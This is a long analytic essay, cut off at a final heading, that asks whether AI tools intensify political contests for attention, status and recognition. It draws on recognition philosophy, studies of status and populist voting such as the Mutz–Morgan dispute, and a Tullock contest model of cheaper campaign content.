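# Does AI Intensify the Contest for Status and Recognition in Politics?

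## Attention, status and recognition: the terms and the claim about AI

People go into politics to get things done, such as cutting a tax, opening a clinic or stopping a war. Many also want attention, respect and a higher rank than their rivals, or want others to stop looking down on their group. "Standing" is a loose term for all of these. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now write a speech, fake a photograph or send a thousand different letters at very little cost. It can also provide an activist with companionship and affirm his views. The newer question is whether such tools make people compete harder for standing than they otherwise would.

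The answer depends on whether people are competing for attention, status or recognition. Everyday speech often blurs these, but a person can have or want one without the others. Suppose a city councillor insults his colleagues on camera and the clips spread, so that the whole city knows his face and most of it despises him. Another councillor has spent ten years getting drains repaired in a single ward, where residents ask her advice about everything, but almost nobody outside the ward could name her. Members of a religious minority, who have no wish to outrank anybody, want the council to license their festival on the same terms as everyone else's and the police to stop searching them more often than their neighbours.

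### Attention, status, recognition

The notorious councillor has attention, meaning the limited time and notice that an audience can give. A resident who spends an evening watching his clips can't spend it reading the drainage committee's minutes. The economist Herbert Simon made the general point in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. He argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits consume lettuce, so more of one leaves less of the other. Simon thought that recipients bear most of the cost of information, and he invited his friends to work out what their newspaper cost them when they included the time they spent reading it.

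People give attention for bad reasons as readily as for good ones. In *Chris Hayes on the attention economy*, an interview by Roberts (2025), the broadcaster points out that almost anyone could get five hundred people in a room to look up by screaming or undressing, but very few could hold their attention for an hour. He argues that the fiercer the competition for attention, the more it favours grabbing attention over holding it. That would explain much of the attention the notorious councillor receives.

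Status is a person's or group's rank in the esteem of others. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define it as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give someone because that person seems able and willing to help them reach their own goals. Status differs from power because people defer to the powerful when they have to. It also differs from being liked, since a council can have pleasant members whom nobody listens to. Because status depends on how able a person seems, a confident person can win it for a skill he lacks.

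Status also depends on the setting. The ward councillor has high status in her own ward but none in the city as a whole, just as a person may be eminent at work but not taken seriously at home.

Recognition means that others acknowledge someone as a person who counts, whether as an equal, as a member of a group or for an achievement. The minority complains of the opposite, misrecognition, in which others ignore its members, demean them or treat them as less than full participants in social life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* reports a definition by the philosopher Heikki Ikäheimo, in which one person takes another *as* something, such as a bearer of rights, and the second person accepts the first as a relevant judge. The second condition excludes forced honour. If a king threatens to punish any subject who fails to honour him, his subjects will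 bow, but he gets no meaningful recognition because they have not chosen to give it.

Recognition for an achievement overlaps with status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, the older idea of honour, which attached to people's place in a social hierarchy, split in modern times into equal respect for everyone capable of autonomy and esteem for what a person has achieved. Stephen Darwall drew a similar line in 1977, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) explains. His "appraisal respect" comes in degrees, and people can earn or lose it. His "recognition respect" means giving proper weight to some fact about a person when deciding how to act, and most philosophers think that everyone can claim it simply by being a person. Residents who admire the ward councillor are appraising her, while members of the minority are asking the council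 to give weight to the fact that they are citizens like the rest. Charles Taylor, Axel Honneth, Nancy Fraser and Francis Fukuyama have built political theories on demands of this second sort.

Hayes thinks attention is necessary for recognition but not sufficient. In Wiener (2025), *Chris Hayes on the Fight for Our Attention*, he describes the notice of strangers online as a "synthetic form" of what people really want, close enough to keep them coming back but never enough to satisfy them. The political theorist William Davies goes further in *The Politics of Recognition in the Age of Social Media*, arguing that nobody ever achieves adequate recognition on digital platforms, so injustice seems to be everywhere. These are interpretations, and neither man offers a measurement, but they are a reason to use a separate word, "reaction", for the immediate, countable response to a post, such as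 a like or a share. Ten thousand likes on a clip of the notorious councillor show that ten thousand accounts were used to like it, perhaps because he made their owners laugh.

### Positional goods

How much of the contest is over a fixed prize depends on these distinctions. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in 1976, and scholars have used it in different ways since. Many philosophers use it for goods whose value to their holder depends on having more of them than other people. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) argues that Hirsch used it in a more basic sense, for scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least without a loss of quality. Examples include Old Master paintings and leadership jobs.

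Status is positional on either reading, since not everyone on the council can be its most respected member. Attention fits Hirsch's version best, because a city's evenings have a fixed number of hours, however the councillors use them. Equal recognition is not positional. The council can license another festival on fair terms without taking a licence from anyone else.

When a group gains equal recognition, a majority that used to rank above it loses a relative advantage, and some members of the majority may feel demoted. So a demand for recognition can start a quarrel over status even when the people making the demand don't want one.

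Hirsch described several things that can happen when many people compete for positional goods, and each has a political version. Crowding can spoil the good, as when so many people post about a council vote that residents stop reading any of the posts. The good can be auctioned, which in politics means it goes to whoever can buy the most advertising. Or competitors may have to do more to get it, as when a candidate who could once introduce herself with a leaflet now needs a daily video to reach the same voters. Hirsch called the competition zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain equals the other's loss. Tyssedal notes that this is only roughly right where supply can grow a little, and that Hirsch worried more about waste, because everyone spends more effort while the prizes stay about the same.

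High rank is scarce within any group, but status belongs to a particular setting, so people can ease the scarcity by forming new groups. A city with forty clubs needs forty people to chair them, and someone who has no standing in the council may be the most admired member of the allotment society.

### Dominance and prestige

An influential account in psychology holds that people can gain status through dominance, which works by intimidating others, or prestige, which works by earning their admiration. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) gave groups of strangers a task and then asked the members to rate one another. Members who scored high on either dominance or prestige had more influence, both in the group's judgment and on a behavioural measure. The researchers then tracked the eyes of new viewers as they watched clips of the sessions, and found that they looked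 longer at dominant people and at prestigious people than at those who were neither. Participants liked the prestigious members but did not much like the dominant ones, which suggests that people can gain attention and influence without being liked.

Researchers dispute whether fear produces *status*. Anderson and colleagues leave dominance out of their review because, they argue, forced compliance is not esteem. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, challenge the two-route model more directly by arguing that the power to harm people, without the ability to benefit them, does not reliably raise a person's status.

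Politics may resolve part of the disagreement, because a politician usually has more than one audience. Jiménez, Flitton and Mesoudi (2021), in *When do people prefer dominant over prestigious political leaders?*, found that both liberals and conservatives see leaders who share their ideology as prestigious and leaders who oppose it as dominant. They also suggest that aggression towards outsiders can earn a leader admiration within the group. On that account, a councillor who humiliates an opponent on camera looks like a bully to half the city but earns real esteem from the other half, whose opinion matters to him. Their caution about the framework also seems fair, because researchers developed it for small groups whose members know one another, and voters have never met most of the people they rank.

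### The AI tools

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that developers train on vast amounts of text until it can write fluently, and then usually train further on judgements of which answers are better. Campaigners can use a chatbot to write speeches, do research and translate at very little cost per page. People who just want to talk about politics can chat with it for as long as they like, and its replies are rarely rude.

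Image and video generators turn a written description into a picture or a clip. The result can show a real candidate at a rally she never attended, and related programs can imitate her voice from a recording.

An agent is an LLM that developers have connected to other software, such as a web browser or an email account, so that it can act as well as write. A resident might tell one to oppose a planning application. The agent could look up who sits on the committee, draft a different letter to each member, send the letters and sort the replies, with little or no supervision.

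Generators and agents mainly make it easier to reach an audience. Chatbots do too, and they may also change the rewards of reaching one, because they offer agreement and praise that people once had to get from other people.

### The claim

The claim that AI intensifies the contest for standing breaks into four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. A desire for standing partly drives political conduct.
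2. AI changes the cost or the rewards of seeking standing.
3. People respond by competing more, or more bitterly.
4. Without AI they would not have done so to the same degree.

The evidence that people want status is fairly strong. Anderson and colleagues reviewed studies from psychology, economics, public health and several other fields, and concluded that people's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on the status others give them, across cultures, ages and personalities. Some psychologists still leave status off their lists of basic motives. Showing that the desire for status shapes politics requires separate evidence. Evidence that people give up policies they want for the sake of status, or change their politics when their status is threatened, would support the premise. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* treats such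 threats as the link between the economic and cultural grievances of far-right voters.

The best direct test here is real evidence against the premise as it applies to voters. In *Status Threat, Partisanship, and Voters’ Conservative Shift Toward Right-Wing Candidates*, Ferrari and Smith (2025) showed randomly chosen white Americans a message about a threat to their group's status, then had them choose between invented candidates with varying positions. Party and policy affected their choices a great deal, while the threat had hardly any effect. The result is weaker evidence against the premise as it applies to candidates and activists, who have more standing at stake than survey respondents. A single message may also be a poor substitute for years of feeling slighted.

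A measured fall in the time or money it takes to reach an audience would support the premise about cost and rewards, as would signs that users value a chatbot's approval. Evidence against it would be that the task was already easy (form letters and photo editing are old), or that audiences discount whatever they suspect a machine made, so that the reward shrinks along with the time and money required. Simon's point about recipients is also relevant, because if the main constraint was always the effort of reading, making writing easier does not remove it.

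"More" and "more bitterly" need separate measures. Researchers can count messages, candidates and petitioners. For bitterness, they can use the definition in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, which describes online political hostility as degrading, malicious or intimidating behaviour towards people because of political differences. The two measures could easily move in opposite directions, for instance if chatbots helped many more residents write to the council and made their letters politer. The premise would be weaker if people simply wrote the same one letter in less time, or if talking to a chatbot left them calmer.

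The comparison with a world without AI is the hardest part, since politics was bitter before any of these tools existed. Amplification means an increase over what would have happened anyway, which a rising trend alone cannot establish. Experiments that give the tools to some people and withhold them from others could establish it, as could comparisons between places that adopted them at different times, though less cleanly. Finding the same trend among people who never used AI would count against amplification. *Social media users experience more political hostility* reports that people who are hostile online also tend to be hostile offline, in very different countries. Those correlations do not clear the platforms of blame, but they suggest that some of what looks like an effect of technology comes from the users themselves. AI may also lower people's status by displacing their work, a separate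 cause of political anger that could operate even if nobody used AI to campaign or argue.

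## How far the need for recognition explains political conflict

Psychologists can show that people want status, but this does not establish that the desire determines any political outcome. Philosophers of recognition go further, arguing that people cannot form a secure sense of who they are unless others acknowledge them, and that some of those who lack acknowledgement will fight for it. If they are right, many conflicts that seem to be about land, wages or laws are partly about recognition, and settling the material dispute will not end them.

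The idea that people fight for recognition goes back to the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Thomas Hobbes had imagined people without a state fighting one another out of self-interest, and Hegel gave that fight a different motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hegel thought that someone who attacks a neighbour's property isn't mainly after the goods. The neighbour took possession without regard for anyone else, and the attacker is reminding him that other people exist.

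### Why recognition has to be mutual

In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), Hegel described how the fight for recognition ends. Two people meet, and each wants the other to confirm that he is free. Each risks his life to prove that he values freedom more than survival. If one kills the other, the survivor has nobody to recognise him. If one gives in and becomes a slave, his recognition is worthless to the master, who refuses to treat him as a competent judge. Hegel concluded that "action from one side only would be useless" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Recognition works only when each side freely gives it to someone it regards as free, and Hegel thought a stable order of rights had to guarantee that equality.

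So a person can defeat an opponent and get no recognition out of it. The notorious councillor may humiliate his rivals every week, but they are the people least likely to respect him for it, and if he really thinks them worthless then their respect would do nothing for him anyway. Hegel's condition also has an odd implication for political resentment. A voter who is furious that ministers look down on him can't have dismissed them altogether as judges, or their opinion wouldn't hurt. (He may also be angry about what their contempt will cost him, which is a different complaint.)

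The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor brought the idea into present-day politics with a 1992 essay in which he called recognition "a vital human need". He argued that people work out who they are in conversation with those who matter to them, such as parents, friends and teachers, and that these conversations can continue in their heads even after the other person has died. Members of a group may therefore come to believe a demeaning picture of it, and Taylor wrote of victims left with "a crippling self-hatred".

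Taylor separated the demand for equal dignity, which means the same rights for everybody, from the demand for acknowledgement of what makes a person or group different. People often make both demands together. When the religious minority asks the council to license its festival on the usual terms, it is asking for equal dignity. If it asked the city's schools to close on the festival day, it would be asking for acknowledgement of a difference. A councillor could easily support the first request and oppose the second.

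### Honneth on injury and Fraser on participation

Taylor's essay was short and exploratory. The German philosopher Axel Honneth built a full theory of social conflict on the same foundation in *The Struggle for Recognition*, which also first appeared in 1992. Honneth thinks people need love, rights and esteem, and that each supports a different way of relating to oneself (Ikäheimo 2022, *Axel Honneth*).

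In this theory, love means caring about someone's well-being for that person's own sake. A child who receives it learns to trust her needs and to express her views without fearing that disagreement will lead to abandonment. Physical abuse damages this trust most deeply, because it destroys a person's confidence that she controls her own body. Rights support self-respect because having the same rights as everyone else lets a person "look others in the eye", a phrase Honneth takes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. Without those rights, a person has reason to doubt that he is anyone's equal. People receive esteem for what they contribute, in modern societies mainly through work. When others treat a person's work or way of life as worthless, they weaken his belief that he has something to offer.

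Honneth thought that being denied rights or esteem can lead people to form political movements, but only if they discover that others share the injury and somebody puts it into words and organises them. He did not expect a lack of love to have this effect. The condition is sensible, since most people who feel slighted never join a movement. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because when slighted people don't join one, a follower of Honneth can say that nobody organised them.

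Critics also doubt that the theory applies everywhere. Honneth judges a society by whether it lets individuals develop and realise themselves, a standard he takes to be implicit in every form of life. Many commentators reply that this is a modern European ideal, and Ikäheimo notes that Honneth has hesitated over the point in his later work.

Nancy Fraser, an American political philosopher, objects to treating misrecognition mainly as a psychological injury. For her, it occurs when institutions apply rules or ways of valuing people that stop some of them from taking part in social life as equals. Her examples include marriage laws that exclude same-sex couples, welfare policies that stigmatise single mothers and racial profiling by the police. On this view, the extra police stops are unjust to members of the religious minority even if they all keep their self-respect. A man who feels deeply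 insulted has a claim of justice only if something also keeps him from participating as an equal. Fraser calls this a "status model", but by "status" she means being a full partner in social life, not rank in others' esteem.

Her approach allows more than one remedy. A legislature could end the exclusion of same-sex couples by letting them marry or by no longer attaching benefits such as health insurance to marriage. The second remedy would not affirm anyone's identity, but it could remove the same barrier.

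Fraser warns that movements that make identity their main concern may displace economic claims, either by ignoring poverty or by assuming that it will disappear once people stop despising the poor. Fraser thinks this assumption is wrong because markets produce inequality in ways that are partly independent of who looks down on whom. The council could license the festival without raising any worshipper's wages. She also warns that these movements may treat identities as fixed, which she calls reification. A group that demands respect for its culture has to define that culture, and its more powerful members usually choose the definition. The elders may then call a young woman disloyal for wanting to change how the festival treats women.

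Both warnings seem right about some movements, though Ikäheimo points out that Fraser's criticism applies more to Taylor than to Honneth. When Honneth writes about identity, he mostly means self-trust, self-respect and self-esteem, none of which commits a group to a fixed culture.

Honneth's theory is more useful than Fraser's for explaining conflict, as opposed to judging it, because it identifies a motive. Fraser's warning about displacement still applies, since an observer, like a movement, can mistake a dispute about money for one about identity.

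### Wanting to be equal and wanting to be superior

Everybody could meet Fraser's standard of equal participation at the same time, but some desires for recognition cannot be satisfied for everyone at once. In 1992 the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama coined two words from *thymos*, Plato's name for the part of the soul that cares about honour. *Isothymia* is the desire to be recognised as other people's equal, and *megalothymia* is the desire to be recognised as their superior.

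A desire for equality is easier to satisfy than a desire for superiority, partly because of arithmetic. Ten people can all treat one another as equals, but they can't all succeed if each wants to stand above each of the others in a shared ranking. Ten people make 45 pairs, and at most one of the two wishes in each pair can come true, so at least 45 of the 90 wishes must fail. Better institutions can change who is disappointed and how much it hurts, but they can't reduce the number of failed wishes below 45. The same holds between groups if each wants the country to be recognisably its own.

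Jean-Jacques Rousseau made a similar complaint in the eighteenth century. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people in modern society had come to crave admiration for what sets them apart, and that this craving trapped them in endless competition and made them depend on one another's opinions.

The two desires can conflict, since people who used to rank higher may see another group's equality as a demotion. Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The Politics of Social Status*, suggest that some men's sense of their own status depends on believing that men rank above women, which would make even a plain demand for equality a threat to them. The desires are also hard to tell apart from outside, because people express both as a demand for respect. Fukuyama warned that a group's demand for equality can become a demand for superiority. One rough test is whether the people making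 the demand would be content if everyone else got the same.

The American political theorist Patchen Markell thinks the trouble starts with the pursuit of recognition itself. He argues in a 2003 book that nobody's identity is settled, because it depends on what people do and how others respond, and neither is predictable. People who demand recognition usually want others to see and respect them as who they already are. In his view, those who seek recognition in order to be secure are therefore mistaken about their own situation, and no amount of recognition can correct the mistake. Markell thinks much injustice comes from arrangements that let some people feel secure and in control by making others bear the uncertainty. He recommends "acknowledgement", which mainly means accepting one's own limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this asks for less than the wholesale affirmation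 of anyone's identity.

Markell also worries that a minority petitioning the state for recognition confirms the state's authority to grant or refuse it. His main historical case is Jewish emancipation in nineteenth-century Prussia, where the state offered rights and expected the new citizens to identify with it in return.

His objection is much stronger against the hope of being finally understood than against a demand for a vote or a festival licence, which a council can grant. But if he is even partly right, some conflicts over recognition will continue no matter what concessions are made. Davies's complaint that nobody gets adequate recognition on digital platforms is related to this argument.

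### Populism and polarisation

*Populism, Polarization, and Misrecognition* (Zurn 2022) is the most direct attempt to apply these theories to recent politics. Zurn cites figures showing that the average vote share of populist parties in Europe rose from about 5.1 per cent in the 1960s to 13.2 per cent. Since populists hold almost every policy view, he defines them by how they appeal to voters. They present politics as a moral crusade and a revolt of ordinary people against a corrupt elite, and they insist that they alone represent the true people. Left-wing populists usually name only the elite as the enemy, while right-wing populists add another, such as immigrants, whom the elite supposedly favours at the people's expense.

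Zurn thinks polarisation has a similar structure. He draws on the political scientist Lilliana Mason, who found that Americans had become much more hostile to the other party even though their opinions on policy remained fairly moderate. Their party had become aligned with their race, religion, region and tastes, so an election result felt like a verdict on all of these. Mason attributes the hostility to a general human readiness to form teams. Zurn objects that this readiness is permanent, so it can't explain why hostility rose when it did.

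Zurn's own answer is that the recognition order changed, meaning the institutions and habits that settle who receives respect and esteem, and for what. From the 1960s, social movements in rich democracies attacked an order that had ranked men above women and white people above everyone else. Some of those who had benefited, mostly white men, resented the loss, and populist politicians won votes by appealing to that resentment. Zurn builds on the political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart, who describe a backlash against liberal values that the 2008 financial crash and growing ethnic diversity made worse.

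A changed recognition order explains the timing better than a theory of permanent instincts does, but it has more trouble explaining why populists do better in some countries than in others. Zurn lists pairs of similar countries in which populists did very differently, including the United States and Canada, and Austria and Norway. Women and minorities gained rights in all four. The change may well have left many people with a grievance, but something else must determine whether populists can use it to win elections, and Zurn allows for the media, political institutions and the economy among the causes.

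He also wants to take populist voters' reasons seriously. His main evidence is a story that the sociologist Arlie Hochschild composed after five years of research among supporters of the conservative Tea Party movement in Louisiana. In the story, a patient white man is queuing for the American Dream when black people, women and immigrants push in ahead of him, and the president waves to them. Hochschild's interviewees agreed that this was how they felt.

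Zurn finds seven complaints in the story. Several appeal to equality, holding that the rules should bind everyone and that the government should keep its promise that patience and work will be rewarded. Others imply that certain people had no right to join the queue. In Fukuyama's terms, the same voter wants both equal treatment and an old superiority, and may not notice that these are different demands. Zurn adds that making a claim, or feeling it strongly, doesn't justify it. No society could satisfy all the claims that different populists make, since some endorse an egalitarian order and others reject it.

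The interviewees' agreement shows how they were willing to describe their feelings. It can't show that the feelings decided their votes.

A more specific argument about esteem, made in recent books by Daniel Markovits, Michael Sandel and David Goodhart, is that populism stems partly from the promise that anyone with talent can rise. If failure proves a lack of merit, people without degrees hear that they have only themselves to blame. Successful people sometimes confirm the suspicion that they look down on others. During the 2010 British election, a microphone caught the prime minister, Gordon Brown, calling a working-class woman a bigot after she had challenged him about immigration. In *Meritocracy and Populism*, Bukodi and Goldthorpe (2021) examine the three books and find growing evidence that people of low status are more likely to support populists. They find weaker evidence that disappointed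 hopes of meritocracy cause the discontent, though it is consistent with the argument.

The theory that a need for recognition drives political conflict risks explaining too much. Zurn also reads the Occupy Wall Street protests against the richest one per cent as a struggle for recognition, because the protesters thought wealthy people had denied them an equal say and proper esteem for their work. That reading is fair, but almost any grievance will fit a theory that covers both Occupy and the Tea Party. The theory can be tested only if researchers measure people's sense of their own standing separately from the politics it is meant to explain.

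### Subjective status and the radical-right vote

Gidron and Hall attempted this with a measure of subjective social status, which they define as the respect or esteem that people believe others give them. They used the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries to place their social position on a ten-point ladder. Among voters in fifteen countries in the 2009 survey, those who placed themselves lower on the ladder were more likely to have voted for a party of the populist right. The link remained after Gidron and Hall controlled for occupation, education, income and employment. With those factors held at their averages, the predicted chance of such a vote was about 6 per cent for someone of medium-high status and about 11 per cent for someone of medium-low status.

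That is nearly double, but roughly nine in ten people of medium-low status still voted for somebody else. Gidron and Hall had expected a sharper peak in support a few rungs above the bottom, among people who still have some status to defend.

In ten of the twelve democracies studied, the self-reported social status of men without a college education fell relative to the rest of their society between about 1990 and 2014. Women with the same schooling started below these men in most of the countries, but the gap narrowed everywhere, and by 2014 the women placed themselves higher than the men in five countries, including Germany and the United States. The fall in these men's status therefore coincided with the rise of the populist right, as the theory requires, but so did many other changes.

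Gidron and Hall say that associations of this kind cannot establish causation. Their vote analysis compares different people at one moment. A low sense of status may push people towards the populist right, or a party that keeps telling its followers that the elite despises them may lower their sense of status. Something else could also produce both the low sense of status and the vote. People who are dissatisfied with their lives, for instance, place themselves lower on the ladder and have many reasons to vote against whoever is in power. The correlation does rule out the simple view that income, education and occupation, as the survey recorded them, account for the whole pattern.

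It is also uncertain what the ladder measures. Bukodi and Goldthorpe object that nobody tells respondents what kind of ladder it is, so some may be reporting their position in income or education. But they point to two studies that reached similar results with an objective scale, based on how often people in different occupations are close friends. An earlier study of British attitudes, by Goldthorpe and Tak Wing Chan, used the same kind of scale to separate status from economic class. Class, not status, predicted whether people held left-wing or right-wing views. The reverse was true of authoritarian and libertarian views, with people of lower status more authoritarian. This supports the idea that status matters in politics separately from economic class.

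Studies that follow the same people over time are stronger because they control for whatever is fixed about a person, such as temperament or upbringing. In his essay for Equitable Growth, the political scientist Tarik Abou-Chadi describes research he and two colleagues did using a long-running survey of German households. They matched people who had lived in the same neighbourhood for at least five years to changes in local rents. Where rents rose more, people on lower incomes became more likely to support the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland, while the level of rent made no such difference.

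In another study, he and Thomas Kurer combined data from eleven European countries between 2002 and 2018 and estimated each worker's risk of unemployment from the rate among people of the same occupation, age group and sex. As the risk rose from low to high, the predicted probability of a radical-right vote rose from 6 to 15 per cent. A partner's risk mattered too, even for people whose own jobs were fairly safe.

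Abou-Chadi concludes that the far right gains support from people with something to lose, and that they fear losing their place in society as well as their income. The findings support the first claim better than the second. Rents and unemployment are economic measures, and a tenant who fears having to move has good material reasons to be angry. Abou-Chadi replies that a tenant who cared mainly about rent would vote for a left-wing party that promised to control it. That may be true, but Abou-Chadi also accepts that centre-left parties have lost credibility on these issues, and Gidron and Hall report that populist-right parties have moved to the left on economics. A worried tenant could therefore choose the far right without thinking about status.

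### The dispute over the 2016 American election

The best-known argument about status and voting concerns Donald Trump's first victory. Mutz (2018), in *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote*, used a representative panel of Americans who answered the same questions in October 2012 and October 2016. She tested whether changes in a person's circumstances or opinions accompanied a shift towards the Republican candidate. Her main analysis measured that shift by how warmly people felt towards the candidates (1,088 people) and how they voted (793 confirmed voters).

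People whose income had fallen or who had lost a job were no more likely than others to move towards Trump. People were more likely to move towards him if they had come to score higher on social dominance orientation, which measures how far someone prefers a hierarchy of groups to equality between them, or if they saw the Democratic candidate as having drifted further from their own views on trade, immigration and China. Mutz takes these patterns as signs that members of dominant groups, such as white people, Christians and men, felt that others were threatening their position.

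The effects were small. The average rise in social dominance orientation added about one percentage point to the probability of a Republican vote, and changes in the candidates' positions on trade added nearly five. On immigration, Trump lost more support than he gained. Mutz says small effects can still matter when a few close states decide an election.

None of these measures directly shows whether people feel that their group is losing rank. The panel had no repeated question about racial status threat, so Mutz relied on social dominance orientation, which other research finds rises when people feel threatened. This is a reasonable but indirect measure, because a person's preference for hierarchy might grow for other reasons, such as spending a summer listening to a candidate he already liked.

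In *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote*, the sociologist Stephen Morgan (2018) reanalyses Mutz's data and argues that her result depends on which answers count as economic. Mutz had also used a separate survey, taken just before the election, to examine why people without a college degree favoured Trump. In Morgan's reworking of that test, these voters were 8.4 percentage points more likely than graduates to choose Trump over Hillary Clinton, after adjusting for party, race and other background characteristics. Adding Mutz's economic measures reduced the gap only to 7.1 points, while adding her measures of status threat reduced it to 0.6.

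Mutz counted opposition to free trade, and the belief that China threatens American jobs, as signs of status threat. Morgan counted both as signs of material interests, along with opinions about the national economy. He also limited the sample to white respondents and removed the adjustment for party, because he thinks education can influence which party a person joins. The table gives his results.

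| What the comparison adjusts for | Extra support for Trump among white people without a degree |
|---|---|
| Background only | 24.2 points |
| Background and material interests | 7.3 points |
| Background, material interests, immigration and foreign policy | 1.0 point |
| Background and status threat | 0.6 points |

Morgan concludes that "the horse race is probably a tie". The two sets of answers overlap so much that either can account for nearly the whole gap, and the data can't show which one actually explains it.

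Morgan also found problems in the panel. Only 51 of the voters had switched parties between the elections, 25 towards Trump and 26 towards Clinton, which is too few to support much of an explanation. Far more people had changed their feelings towards the candidates, and there his material measures accounted for 8.5 per cent of the variation and the status measures for 3.5 per cent. The higher material figure may not favour an economic explanation, because a single question, on whether the national economy had improved, accounts for 7.9 per cent when taken alone. People tend to call the economy bad when they dislike the president, so their answers may be a result of their politics. Morgan concedes this, and adds that the same doubt applies to social dominance orientation.

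Mutz (2018), in *Response to Morgan*, defends her classification. She cites a large body of research in which people's opinions on trade depend on what they think it does to the country and how they feel about foreigners, and have little to do with their own jobs or skills. Research on immigration has mostly found the same pattern. She also rejects Morgan's treatment of party loyalty, which she thinks forms early in life and rarely changes.

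She has good evidence against the idea that voters were protecting their own finances, but weaker evidence that they were protecting their status instead. Someone with a secure job may oppose a trade agreement because the factory in the next town closed, which is neither self-interest nor a wish to keep his group dominant. Fear of China is also ambiguous. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Status* (Political Violence at a Glance) points out that a voter may simply be worried about a war. Fiorina (2024) likewise notes that one researcher may treat a variable as cultural while another treats it as economic.

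Morgan also questions how to tell status threat from plain racial prejudice. Mutz would reply that they are different beliefs, since prejudiced people see minorities as inferior, while people who feel status threat see them as strong enough to take over. The distinction is clear in theory, but neither the dominance scale nor the immigration question can separate the two.

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because the researcher decides who feels the threat. Mutz cites one in which reminding white Americans that they would soon be a minority raised support for Trump among both Democrats and Republicans, though the participants were not a representative sample. The more recent experiment by Ferrari and Smith found hardly any effect on which candidates people chose. Panel surveys could help more if they directly asked the same people every year or two how much respect they think they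 and their group receive, starting well before a campaign gives them a reason to say they receive too little.

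## What cheaper political content does to a contest for attention

Even if people in politics compete partly for standing, a tool that makes speeches and videos cheaper won't necessarily make them compete harder. When everyone's costs fall by the same proportion, such as 90 percent, rivals can produce ten times as much for the same money and still finish in the same order.

### Two councillors and a prize

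The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model of such contests in 1980. Corchón's *The theory of contests* introduces it with two parties that buy advertising to win office. Each party's chance of winning equals its share of all the advertising, so a party that buys three-quarters of it has a 75% chance of winning. The model only illustrates how incentives can work, and its numbers aren't evidence about any real election.

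Suppose the notorious councillor and the ward councillor both want to lead the council. The post is worth 100 to each of them, a campaign video costs 1 to make, and each councillor's chance of winning equals his share of the videos. If each has made 25 videos, one more would raise its maker's chance from 25 in 50 to 26 in 51. That gain of 0.98 percentage points is worth 0.98 to him, which is less than the video costs, so he doesn't make it. If he had made only 24, the next video would have been worth 1.02, so he would have made it. At 25 each, neither can gain by making more or fewer videos unless the other also changes his number. More generally, with n equal rivals, a prize V and a cost c per video, each rival makes (n − 1)V/(n²c) videos.

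If an AI tool cuts the cost of a video to 0.1 for both councillors, each makes 250 videos instead of 25, still spends 25 in total and still has an even chance. The cost per video doesn't affect total spending or the odds because both councillors make proportionally more videos as the cost falls.

The residents may be worse off, because they face 500 videos instead of 50 and have no more time to watch them. The model counts only what the rivals spend, so it leaves out the attention the videos take from recipients, which was Herbert Simon's concern.

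### Uneven costs, new entrants and bigger prizes

Suppose only the notorious councillor gets the tool, and it halves his cost per video. He makes about 44 videos to her 22, and his chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Both spend slightly less, about 22 each instead of 25, because she has less reason to spend on a race she will probably lose and he doesn't need to spend as much to stay ahead.

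It does give her a strong reason to get the tool too. After subtracting what they spend, he can expect to gain 44 from the contest and she can expect 11, compared with 25 each at the start. If she adopts the tool as well, both return to 25. If the tool requires a subscription that costs 5, each councillor is still better off buying it whatever the other does, so both buy it and end up with 20. They would have done better if nobody had invented it, which is the kind of waste that worried Hirsch.

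Rivals are often unequal before AI arrives. An incumbent with a press office might pay 1 to make a video that costs a challenger 4. The incumbent then wins four times in five, and each side spends 16 in total. If AI lowers the challenger's cost to 1, the odds become even and each side spends 25. In this model, both sides spend more when AI helps the weaker side catch up, and less when it helps the stronger side extend its lead.

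Cheap tools may also bring in new people. Before producing anything, anyone who wants an audience faces a fixed cost F, such as the time it takes to build a website or learn to edit video. Each of n equal rivals for a prize V expects to gain V/n² after subtracting the cost of output, so newcomers keep arriving until V/n² falls to F. The table shows what happens when F falls from 4 to 1 and V stays at 100.

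| Entry cost F | Entrants | Output spending per entrant | Total output spending | Total entry costs | Losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 9 |

With ten entrants instead of five, each spends less on content because the chance of winning is only one in ten, but together they spend more. Including entry costs, total spending equals the value of the prize in both cases. There are also five more losers, which may matter more than the spending if they entered to gain respect. The model can't show whether losing will make them bitter.

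Corchón notes that the same formula can also describe a prize that rivals divide, a description that fits attention better than a council leadership. When rivals divide an audience, nobody loses outright, but each entrant's share falls from a fifth to a tenth.

Spending also rises in proportion to the prize. If the leadership were worth 200, two equal rivals would spend 50 each. AI might enlarge a prize, for example by translating a councillor's videos for residents who couldn't follow them before.

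Cheaper content can therefore intensify a contest by closing a gap between rivals, starting a race to buy the tools, letting in newcomers or making victory worth more. An increase in the number of videos is not enough on its own to intensify it.

### Where politics departs from the model

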